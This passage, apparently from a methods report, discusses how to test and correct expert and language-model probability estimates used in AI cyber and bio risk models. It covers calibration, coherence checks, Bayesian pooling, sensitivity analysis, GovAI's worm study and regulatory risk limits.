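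Lorenz and Fritz revised this study, so readers may find different numbers for it. The first version, from February 2026, reported correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 and covered 16 agents on Cybench and 12 on CyberGym. The later version added more agents, three open-weight models and direct tests of memorisation. It also reported how often the stated ranges contained the true value. The first version had named this as part of the test but had not included it among its main measures.

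The ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, and 39% is far below any confidence level normally used in a risk model. By the standard in the first version, the models' best guesses passed but their ranges did not. Cooke and his colleagues found the same weakness in most human experts, and it makes the final risk estimate look too certain.

The best guesses were much better calibrated. Lorenz and Fritz compared estimated and actual rates within groups of similar estimates, then simulated how large the gaps would be for a perfectly calibrated panel. On CyberGym, the models' average gaps were 2.1 to 4.5 points, while chance alone would produce at most about 0.6, so the models were miscalibrated, but only slightly. On the other two benchmarks, each success rate comes from only 40 tasks, so even a perfectly calibrated panel could show a gap of around 4 points, and no model clearly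 exceeded that.

The Brier score gives a similar result. GPT-5.1 scored 0.129 over all 73 rates, with a reliability term of 0.006, a resolution term of 0.040 and an uncertainty term of 0.163. The model's ability to tell strong agents from weak ones improved its score far more than miscalibration worsened it. CyberGym accounts for 95% of the tasks behind these figures, so they provide little evidence about the other two benchmarks.

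### Adding and removing evidence

An estimator should do better with relevant evidence than without it. In the first version of their study, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the benchmark test after hiding the names and descriptions of the agents, the benchmark, or both. The table shows the results with nothing hidden and with both hidden.

| Benchmark | Correlation with numbers only | Correlation with full information |
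|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Near zero or negative | Above 0.85 |
| CyberGym | About 0.5–0.7 | Above 0.94 |
| BountyBench | About 0.82 | Above 0.92 |

On Cybench, the estimates were no better than noise without the agent and benchmark names. Most of the improvement from including the names came from knowing which agent was being tested, not which benchmark. BountyBench lists three results for each agent, so a model can find patterns in the numbers even without the names.

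If a model's estimates had barely changed when the names were removed, it would have been ignoring the information or getting its answers from somewhere else. Memorisation was a concern with Cybench because its early results came out before either frontier model's training data ended. The sharp fall on Cybench could reflect either reasoning about the agents or recall, since a model that had memorised the score of Claude 3 Opus couldn't use that memory once the researchers had replaced the name with a letter. Lorenz and Fritz had first argued that the fall ruled out memorisation.

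The revised version has better evidence on whether the models were remembering published scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for each agent's Cybench score without giving them any other results or descriptions, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 points in the main test. For agents whose results appeared after each model's training data ended, the main-test errors rose to 5.3 and 6.7 points. There were only 11 such agents for GPT-5.1 and eight for Claude Opus 4.1, so the increase could be due to chance. Memory may have helped a little, but it doesn't explain most of the accuracy.

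The direction of a model's update is easier to check than its size. Suppose an estimate of 25% for the malware step rests on 20 past attempts, five of them successful, and a new trial finds that 10 of 20 similar attempts succeeded. Pooling the evidence gives 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. Updates to 26% and 60% are both in the right direction, but 26% barely reflects the new trial, and 60% is higher than even the trial's 50% success rate.

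Real evidence seldom comes with such a clear answer. In the sea-level study, the newer measurements showed each ice sheet adding only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres beyond its earlier trend, so it made sense for GPT-5.1 to lower its estimates. Whether it lowered them by the right amount depends on how useful a few recent years are for predicting the next three centuries. Researchers can also add facts that should not affect an estimate, such as the street address of the company under attack, and count any change in the estimate as error.

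Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues (2025) ran four checks on the predecessor of the language-model estimator used in the ransomware study. Murray and colleagues summarise the results in their methodology paper.

| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from a description how long the fastest human team took on a Cybench exercise | The estimates picked up differences in difficulty | Whether exercises that are hard for competitors matter to criminals |
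| Raise the difficulty of the hardest exercise an AI system can solve | Estimated help to attackers increased | Whether it increased by the right amount |
| Change the attackers' skill and the company's defences | The estimates moved in sensible directions | Whether they started at the right level |
| Compare the estimates with two human groups | They were close to one group in trend and reasoning | Which group was right |

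The second and third checks would catch an estimator that misunderstood the scenario, but an estimator that always gave half the true probability would pass both. Estimates can also follow a general upward trend and still contain local errors, such as the dips in the ransomware study's risk curve.

### Coherence across related questions

Probabilities for related events must obey certain rules, and a violation proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They took 1,587 questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, had another language model write related ones, and asked the forecaster each question separately.

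| Rule | Typical violation |
|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 22 points |
| The probabilities of all the separate possible outcomes add up to 100% | 47 points |
| A narrower event is no more likely than a broader one that includes it | 2 points |

The first two figures are square roots of the average squared violation. The third is a plain average that includes the many pairs with no violation. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 122%, at least one of them is off by 11 points or more, whether or not the event happens.

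A risk modeller can apply similar checks to estimates for an attack. Suppose a language model gives probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50% for three successive steps, which multiply to 10% for the whole attack, but gives 25% when asked directly about the whole attack. The two estimates can't both be right, and the modeller can find this inconsistency in a few minutes.

Finding an inconsistency doesn't show how to correct it. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a 40% chance that a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate will win by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both estimates. If they are 40% and 30%, the first estimate was right and the correction makes it wrong.

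In their results, making forecasts coherent did little for accuracy. Moving every set of forecasts to the nearest coherent numbers removed all the violations but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also made the forecasts fully coherent, but the score got 4% worse. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6% and reduced the violations by 42% to 53%, depending on the rule. The largest improvement, 9.3%, came from a model the researchers had trained on past outcomes to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%.

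Coherence is still informative if nobody has adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them consistent. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Paleka and colleagues, who found that more consistent language models tend to be more accurate. But if a developer forces the answers to fit together, their consistency is no longer evidence of anything else, so it is better to run the coherence test on the raw estimates.

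A set of estimates can be coherent and still be much too low. Suppose the true chances in the ransomware scenario are 60% for the phishing, 50% for the malware if the phishing works, and 50% for reaching the goal if both work. A language model estimates 30%, 25% and 25%, half the true value at each step.

| Outcome of an attempt | True chance | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The phishing fails | 40% | 70% |
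| The phishing works but the malware fails | 30% | 22.5% |
| The malware works but the group misses its goal | 15% | 5.6% |
| The attack succeeds | 15% | 1.9% |

The model's estimates add up to 100%, and later stages are never more likely than earlier ones. The direct estimate for the whole attack, 1.9%, equals the product of the steps. If a better AI system raised the true chances, the model's estimates would rise in proportion. Yet 1.9% is only one-eighth of the true probability of a successful attack. Only testing the model on questions with known answers could reveal this error, and only if its estimates were too low on those questions too.

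### Stability across wordings and models

Estimates should not depend on details irrelevant to the quantity being estimated. Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five simulated security specialists with five copies of a general "superforecaster" role and asked the malware questions again. GPT-5.1's estimates changed by 3.0 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1's by 1.9, and the direction differed between the two models. These changes are small compared with the 16.6-point gap between the two human groups. They also suggest that the specialists' invented backgrounds contributed little knowledge.

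Murray and colleagues tested stability by describing the same AI systems to their estimator once by their Cybench results and once by their BountyBench results. The estimates of how much the systems would help attackers were within 3.6 points of each other, and the researchers concluded that the estimator was internally consistent. An estimator that ignored the benchmarks and always gave the same answer would have shown no difference at all, so this check is informative only alongside evidence that the estimates change with the systems' ability.

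Large changes in an estimator's answers are strong evidence against it because, as with two human panels, the gap between the answers sets a minimum for the error. The ambiguous question about ransoms changed most of the starting values by a factor of more than three, and switching models changed the estimated number of criminal groups from 27 to 175.

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the error from random variation. If answers to the same prompt vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 1 point. That average will still contain any error that comes from the wording or the training data. Agreement across many models, such as the 241 that put existential risk near 10%, doesn't rule out that error either.

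### From a benchmark score to a real attack

A model's success on a proxy test supports its estimate of the real quantity only if both tasks require the same knowledge. Benchmark questions, like seed questions for experts, mainly test whether a model knows which AI agents are strongest. Estimating how often a gang's malware works also requires information about failures that victims never report, and the model has no list of nearby answers to interpolate between. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that this gap between the two tasks remains however well models do on benchmarks.

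GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost the same Brier scores on all three benchmarks, so the proxy test gave no reason to prefer either model. But their estimates of the number of criminal groups using the most capable AI system differed by a factor of 6.5. Although both models passed the test, at least one of these estimates must be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

Benchmark scores are percentages, so they don't measure how well a model estimates counts, and the largest disagreements in the ransomware study were over counts. A closer proxy would be to ask the model how many victims ransomware groups will name on their websites next month, or how many attacks an insurer will record next quarter. The seed questions for human experts would also work, provided the answers are not in the model's training data.

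### Live forecasting questions

Questions about future events test a wider range of knowledge than benchmarks do, and nobody can have memorised the answers. They also let researchers compare language models directly with the people who have the best forecasting records.

Many early comparisons were backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. Backtests are fast, but knowledge of the outcome can leak in. The model may have read about the event in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. A web search limited to earlier dates can still return a page that someone updated later. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaks, but the answer leaks on a fifth of the questions and it scores 0.01 on those. Its overall score will be 0.162, which makes its error look 19% lower than it really is.

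The choice of questions can also bias a backtest. A question about whether something will happen by December can close in March only if the event has already happened. A backtest in April that keeps only closed questions will therefore contain too many early "Yes" answers. Developers may also adjust a system repeatedly until it does well on the same old questions. Yuan and colleagues reduced the risk of leaks by using questions written after GPT-5.1's training data ended and by searching only for earlier news. A live test removes that risk because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

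*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. As of mid-2025, the best models appeared to beat the site's general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of superforecasters.

A year later, AI systems had nearly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. Epoch AI points out that the outcomes are unknown when the systems answer. One of the leading systems, Cassi, splits a question into smaller ones,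 searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then uses their reasoning to make the final forecast.

Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, the Institute has to compare them with newer systems through a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but its objection to the old baseline is fair.

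The other objection, from Dominus (2026), is that forecasters on ForecastBench receive the current market price with each market question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 scored worse than that price. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would seem to beat it at the 5% level by luck, and none was convincingly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a version of Cassi and the superforecasters' median, so the criticism applies to people as well. Parity on these questions partly shows that models and superforecasters can both make good use of a market price, which they would not have when estimating the chance that a gang's malware works.

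Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. The table shows how a team of the best AI systems did against the professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's average score per question | Significant difference? |
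|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly six points on either side. Either team could really be ahead by several points, but a gap like the one in 2025 is very unlikely. When Metaculus ranked people and AI systems together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

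In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with a company that builds such systems.

The best AI systems are about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but risk modellers can't assume that the language model they use is as good. A team of all 274 AI systems in the Metaculus test scored 12.1 points below the professionals, so the choice of system matters a great deal. The strongest systems search for news and combine many forecasts, while the panels in the ransomware study worked from a briefing document. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models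 are only about six months behind specialised ones, which would make this difference temporary.

The type of question may matter for longer. Alexander argues that researchers now need to find out how much forecasting skill declines on less ordinary questions, starting with conditional ones. Most questions in a risk model are conditional, and many concern quantities that nobody will ever observe. Matching superforecasters is also a limited achievement in forecasting AI, since they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI systems would win the Olympiad gold medal they went on to win.

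### Giving human panels the same tests

A validator who requires these tests of a language model should require them of experts too. Seed questions already test people's accuracy and ranges, and many experts would fail the standard for ranges that the language models failed. Coherence tests are just as easy to run. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 would have done badly on one, because they predicted that all occupations would be automated 69 years after all tasks.

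Testing how people respond to evidence is much harder than testing how language models do. An expert can revise an estimate after reading an extra report, but can't then forget the report and give an estimate without it. Someone who has just said 30% may also stay near 30% to seem consistent, and the organisers would wrongly conclude that the report was unimportant. A language model can start each question with no record of earlier ones, though Lorenz and Fritz point out that a model that doesn't see its other answers is more likely to contradict them.

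Human experts tire too quickly to answer large numbers of repeated questions. The benchmark tests required 292 answers from each role, one for every hidden result at each of four levels of information. At five minutes an answer, a human expert would need about 24 hours and would probably be answering carelessly long before the end. The two language models gave 2,920 answers in 80 minutes for about $350.

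Organisers can avoid memory and anchoring effects by randomly assigning experts to different versions of the evidence or wording. They then need many more experts, because differences between people hide the effect of the change. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect requires about 63 experts in each group, whereas the ransomware study had nine in total.

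## Correcting estimates and using them in decisions

Once the tests are done, a risk modeller still has to enter a number for every step of the attack. They could copy the panel's answer, or treat it as imperfect evidence of the true value and adjust it if necessary.

### An expert's answer as a measurement

Peter Morris, Robert Winkler and Dennis Lindley developed the mathematics of the second approach in the 1970s and early 1980s. The person making the decision starts with their own probabilities for the possible true values. They then ask how likely the expert would be to give this answer if each value were the true one, and combine the two with Bayes' rule:

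updated probability of a value ∝ starting probability of that value × probability of the expert's answer if that value is true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term describes the expert. An expert who usually answers too high would probably give a high answer even if the true value were moderate, so their high answer should change the estimate less.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, 50% becomes zero and there is no upper or lower limit. If the modeller's uncertainty and the expert's error both roughly follow bell curves in log-odds, the updated estimate is a weighted average of the modeller's initial estimate and the expert's, with more weight on the more precise one.

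Suppose a modeller has seen no evidence that AI helps with the malware step, so their starting estimate is the 25% baseline. An expert then says 60%. With equal weights, the calculation is:

25% → ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10

60% → ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

average = −0.35 → about 41%

Equal weights are right only if the modeller thinks the two numbers are equally reliable. The table shows how the result changes with the expert's weight.

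| Weight on the expert | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 51% |

Results on seed questions can help set the weight and reveal a bias. If this expert has typically overstated the odds by a factor of 1.5, the modeller would first lower the answer from 60% to 50%, which would reduce the equal-weight result to 37%.

The modeller also needs to know what the expert had seen. Participants in the malware workshop knew the 25% baseline before they answered. If an expert has already moved their answer towards 25%, averaging it with 25% counts the baseline twice, so the resulting 41% is too low.

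### Combining several experts

Suppose that five experts all say 60%, and that each answer is as uncertain as the modeller's starting estimate, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If the experts' errors are independent, the panel gets five times the weight of the starting estimate, and the combined estimate is 54%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated forecasts gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), so the five count as about 1.7 independent experts. The combined estimate falls to 46%, and its 80% range widens from 41–66% to 28–65%.

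With that correlation, even a thousand experts would provide less information than two independent ones. A modeller who can pay for more evidence would usually learn more from a small trial than from a sixth expert who has read the same reports.

This method needs figures for each expert's bias, precision and correlation with the others, and for AI risk panels these are mostly guesses. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviewed research on expert judgement for safety engineering and found no evidence that complicated ways of combining opinions beat simple ones. It cites a review of twenty years of forecasting studies, which concluded that a plain average is often best. When a modeller knows nothing that distinguishes the experts, the Bayesian calculation also gives them equal weights. It then mainly helps in practice by stopping the modeller from treating five similar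 opinions as five independent pieces of evidence.

Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many elicitations on climate and energy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan generally prefers to display the range of experts' judgements rather than combine them. If experts have very different theories of how something works, the combined distribution may not represent what any of them believes. Morgan is firmest about not combining judgements when the risk model is non-linear, meaning that its output doesn't change in proportion to its input.

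In the malware workshop, Group A's average estimate for the hardest exercise was 71.7% and Group B's was 38%. Suppose that an attack has three such steps, each with the same probability. Group A's figure gives a 37% chance of completing all three and Group B's gives 5%, for an average of 21%. Averaging the inputs before multiplying gives only 16.5%. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by taking each simulation run's values from one expert. But a reader who sees only the final average still won't learn that Group A's estimate implies about seven times the chance of success that Group B's does.

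### When to correct for past mistakes

If a panel's past forecasts were mostly too low, it is tempting to raise its new ones. Whether that helps depends on how many independent outcomes the analyst has. Suppose that a panel's errors average b, the bias, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of s. If the analyst estimates the bias from n past outcomes and subtracts it from a new forecast, the expected squared errors are:

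without the correction: b² + s²

with the correction: s² + s²/n

The correction therefore helps only if the bias is larger than s/√n. With 25 independent outcomes, the bias must exceed a fifth of s. Results on AI benchmarks may have a correlation of about 0.7 with one another. If so, any number of them would provide at most as much information as 1.43 independent outcomes, and the bias would have to exceed 0.84 s. With so little evidence, the analyst could easily mistake one surprise for a lasting bias.

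Forecasts of yes-or-no events require even more data. Suppose an expert gives a 25% probability to each of a set of events that actually have a 40% chance of happening. An analyst would need about 70 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The past questions must also resemble the new one. Experts underestimated AI's progress on tests but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory, so raising all their estimates would have made the laboratory forecasts worse. Rae and Alexander warn that trying to compensate for a bias that a whole panel might share is "a recipe for dramatically increasing rather than decreasing error".

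Reasonable corrections can move an estimate in opposite directions. Rae and Alexander describe work by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, who found that average probabilities match outcomes better after they are moved further from 50%. One reason is that people allow for their own ignorance by staying near the middle, and their average is still too cautious. This correction would raise a panel's estimate of 60%, while combining that estimate with a 25% baseline would lower it. Without outcomes for similar questions, the modeller can't tell which adjustment is better, so they should report the original estimate alongside any corrected one.

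Widening experts' ranges is much easier to justify than moving their best guesses. Most of the 530 experts in Cooke's collection failed the calibration test, and Morgan summarises 21 studies, with over 10,000 questions, that also found people's ranges too narrow. Physicists have made the same mistake with careful measurements. For more than two decades, the recommended ranges for the speed of light excluded today's best value.

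Seed questions can show how much to widen experts' ranges. If a panel's 90% ranges contain only half the true values, and its errors roughly follow a bell curve, the analyst should widen the ranges by a factor of about 2.4. There are no outcomes from which to learn a correction to the best guess for the probability of a catastrophe, so the analyst should leave that guess unchanged and show how much other plausible values would change the result.

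### How errors grow in a risk model

Small errors in the estimate for each step of an attack can produce a large error in the overall probability. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a true probability of 50%, and experts estimate each at 60%. The true chance of completing all five is 3.1%, but the experts' estimates give 7.8%. Each estimate is 1.2 times the true value, so the result is too high by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

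If some estimates are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel. The table is based on the assumption that each of the five estimates is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.2.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | A factor of 1.5 |
| 0.5 | A factor of 2.0 |
| 1 | A factor of 2.5 |

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that turns out to be better than expected at writing malware will probably also be better than expected at hiding it. If a simulation draws the probabilities of success at these two tasks separately, it will produce too few cases where both are high or both are low, so the final range will be too narrow.

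Estimating the correlations is difficult because their number grows faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45, and the correlation for each pair is another uncertain judgement. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to keep risk models small. A modeller can also run the simulation twice, once with independent inputs and once with inputs that all rise and fall together, to see how much the assumption about correlation changes the result.

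### Asking for the total or for its parts

Some researchers doubt that risk modellers should break the question down. They would describe an AI system's abilities to cybersecurity experts and ask directly how much damage the system will cause in a year. The experts can then account for effects that a chain of multiplied probabilities leaves out. For example, if attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders may also use AI to find flaws in their own software, though they can be slow to install the patches. Any of these effects could change the total damage far more than a better estimate for the malware step would.

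Modellers who prefer narrow questions reply that experts find them easier to reason about. Several studies from the late 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question down produced better judgements. To answer a question about total damage, each expert has to build a risk model in their head, and their models may differ. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which people need to know when they choose between defences. But the modellers concede that they may lose the benefit of narrow questions when they multiply the answers together, and that their risk models don't capture how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

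Experts often agree more closely on narrow questions than on the total. Supporters of narrow questions think this is partly because the experts are all picturing the same scenario. Critics think that experts who agree on the parts but not on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that the organisers have hidden this disagreement by choosing the structure themselves. Organisers could test these explanations by asking for both the narrow estimates and the total, then showing each expert the total that their narrow estimates imply. If an expert rejects that total even after everyone has clarified the scenario, the problem is probably the structure.

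Rae and Alexander call the evidence from other fields mixed. Breaking a question down lets different specialists answer different parts, and some of their errors may cancel, but the breakdown itself can be wrong. Rae and Alexander add that if experts are valuable because they understand how a system works, an organiser who imposes a structure on them loses much of that value. Nobody appears to have scored both methods against outcomes for AI risk. Until someone does, it makes sense to use both and investigate any large gap between the results.

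### A study of computer worms

GovAI, a research nonprofit, used both methods in its 2026 study of worms that encrypt or destroy data, and based policy advice on the results. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017. GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms relied on leaked American government hacking tools that could take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI calls such tools "elite exploits" and thinks worms of this kind are rare mainly because the tools are hard to make.

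The study asked what would happen if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. It assumed by default that anyone could download the AI model, and that the model had no safeguards. The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from low-skilled hackers to states. For each class it multiplies the probability that the attackers are capable of releasing a worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing to. It then combines the results:

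P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If there were only two classes, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, the chance of an attack would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Multiplying the overall probability by the damage from a major worm gives the expected damage from the first attack. GovAI left out later attacks because the first might inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their defences. By this method, the AI ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage.

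GovAI also questioned cybersecurity experts and superforecasters directly, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The table shows their median answers for 2026.

| | Without further AI progress | With the AI ability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
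| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

The absolute figures aren't very consistent. GovAI used the experts' 12% to calculate an expected loss of about $2.4 billion a year from the first major worm, but the same group's median answer for all worms was $15 billion. Smaller and later attacks could account for some of the difference. But the largest worms probably cause most of the damage, and the historical average is only about $1 billion a year, so GovAI considered the $15 billion implausible and relied more on its other methods. The increases were much more consistent, at 3 to 4.5 times.

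GovAI advised AI companies to test their models for the ability to develop elite exploits, and to consider safeguards if they find it. This advice would still make sense if the estimates were far off. If the added damage were a third of GovAI's lowest figure, it would still be over $300 million a year, and testing for one ability costs far less than that. Choosing between release policies requires better estimates. The median respondents thought that keeping the model closed, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk, but they disagreed widely about how much. GovAI did not recommend one policy over the others.

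The respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach this ability soon looked too late. Their median dates were around 2030, but in early 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. GovAI concluded that such a model, if freely available without safeguards, might already meet its condition. Because respondents gave separate estimates of when the ability would arrive and how much damage it would cause, the error in the dates did not carry over into the damage estimates.

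### Sensitivity analysis and rankings

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input changes. A simplified version of the worm calculation multiplies the chance of a major attack, given the AI ability, by the damage it would cause. GovAI considered $10 billion a reasonable lower figure for that damage and about $150 billion a rough upper limit.

| Chance of an attack | Expected damage if a worm costs $10 billion | Expected damage if it costs $150 billion |
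|---|---|---|
| 15% (superforecasters) | $1.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 41% (experts) | $4.1 billion | $61.5 billion |

Using the experts' estimates instead of the superforecasters' changes the result by a factor of less than three, but the assumed damage changes it by a factor of 15. GovAI set the damage range itself, from past worms and insurers' scenarios, so that respondents could concentrate on cybersecurity questions. The panel therefore did not estimate the most influential input in this simplified version. Better data on the cost of past attacks would reduce the uncertainty more than another round with the same experts.

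The next step is to check whether any plausible result would change the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and prevents 30% of the damage. It is worth buying if expected damage exceeds about $1.7 billion a year. Three of the four results in the table are well above that, and the fourth is only slightly below. A company could reasonably buy the safeguard without knowing which panel was right.

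Analysts should also change several inputs at once, because an error that experts share would affect all of them. Even then, sensitivity analysis can't measure the effect of something the risk model leaves out, such as a rise in the number of criminals once attacks become profitable.

Rankings are often still correct when errors make the absolute numbers useless. Suppose a risk model estimates yearly damage at $20 billion and predicts that three protective measures would prevent 40%, 25% and 10% of it. If the true damage is only $2 billion, the savings are a tenth of the estimate, but the order is the same. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement among several risk models on the order of measures may matter more for decisions than whether any of them has the right total.

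A ranking can't show whether any of the measures is worth its price. If each costs $1 billion a year, all three are worth buying when the damage is $20 billion, but none of them is when the damage is $2 billion. Rankings can also be wrong if experts' errors differ between the options, for instance if they overestimate how well staff training works but not how well software updates work. Rae and Alexander want researchers to stop making certain claims based on processed expert opinions, including definitive rankings of shipping risks.

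Nuclear power provides a more encouraging example. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of individual parts. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulator withdrew some of its support for the study in early 1979, a few weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the study had concluded that small failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic accidents regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with small failures of that kind.

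### When the estimate is close to a limit

Errors matter most when an estimate is close to a limit set by a rule. Suppose a regulator allows an annual risk of 1% for a human-caused epidemic, and experts put the risk at 1.5%, as they did in the biorisk survey for models with several dangerous abilities. If that figure could be wrong threefold in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.5%, so it could be below or above the limit.

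To go further, the regulator needs to say how likely each part of that range is. If it is a 90% range and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 73% chance that the risk is above the limit. A regulator who considers delaying a safe model and releasing an unsafe one equally bad should act as if the limit has been exceeded. The regulator should allow the release only if delaying a safe model would be more than 2.7 times as bad as releasing an unsafe one.

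Many safety rules instead put the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, and the true risk could be up to three times its estimate, the estimate has to be 0.33% or lower. If new trials reduced that factor to 1.7, an estimate of 0.58% would be enough. This gives developers a reason to pay for trials, provided that the regulator, not the developer, decides how uncertain the estimate is.

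Which figure to compare with the limit also depends on how the limit is defined. The 1.5% is the middle of the range, but the risk could be much further above it than below, so the average over the whole curve is about 1.9%. The average is the right figure if the limit applies to expected harm. An estimate can therefore be below the limit on one definition and above it on the other. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that certain AI abilities might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. With a limit of 1%, almost any correction to that estimate would determine whether it is above or below the limit.

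Developers could take advantage of this. In the biorisk survey, the experts' estimate before they assumed the new AI abilities was 0.3%. A developer could argue that AI's contribution is unproven and combine 0.3% with 1.5% at equal weights in log-odds, which gives about 0.67%, well below the limit. This is the same calculation that turned 25% and 60% into 41%, and the weights are no easier to defend or refute. Regulators should therefore require developers to choose their correction method before they see the estimates and to publish the uncorrected figures too.

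### The case against numerical estimates

Rae and Alexander accept that experts deserve special attention when reasoning about causes they understand well, such as how a fire spreads through a building. They don't think this extends to estimates of the probability of rare disasters, because experts almost never get feedback on such estimates and there are too few disasters to show whose estimates are good.

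Rae and Alexander's second argument is that elicitation protocols, expert panels and simulations make an estimate look more trustworthy, whether or not they make it more accurate. They cite a review that found over thirty papers in shipping-accident research alone that proposed using Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) to process expert opinions. None of the papers gave evidence that this improved accuracy. A company that has been through such a process may believe it has dealt with a danger when it has only produced a number. They conclude that experts' risk assessments are "not fit for purpose when used as truth-engines", and would rather use experts to describe the dangers and explain what is uncertain.

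Morgan's objections are narrower. Like Colson and Cooke, Morgan questions whether anyone has predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave. Morgan also insists that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research. But *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan's 2014 paper, presents careful elicitation as a useful addition to other evidence when a decision can't wait for the research.

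AI companies and governments have weeks or months to decide whether to release or restrict a model. If they refuse to estimate the risk, they still have to decide, and the decision then rests on somebody's unstated judgement. GovAI points out that such judgements are biased too, and that a written estimate at least lets others see where they disagree with it.

Replacing numbers with words can make risk estimates less informative. Morgan reports that members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency were asked what probabilities they associated with the words used in the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of about 10,000. If a panel like that agreed that a catastrophe was "not likely", its members could still have very different probabilities in mind.

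An explicit number is easier to correct than a vague warning, but this answers Rae and Alexander only if somebody corrects the number. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the assumptions behind every input, with the evidence for each, and revising the risk model when a much more capable AI system appears or an assumption fails. The worm study would have needed such a revision within months. If nobody is responsible for these revisions, the critics are right that the number mainly provides false reassurance.

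### What regulators ask for

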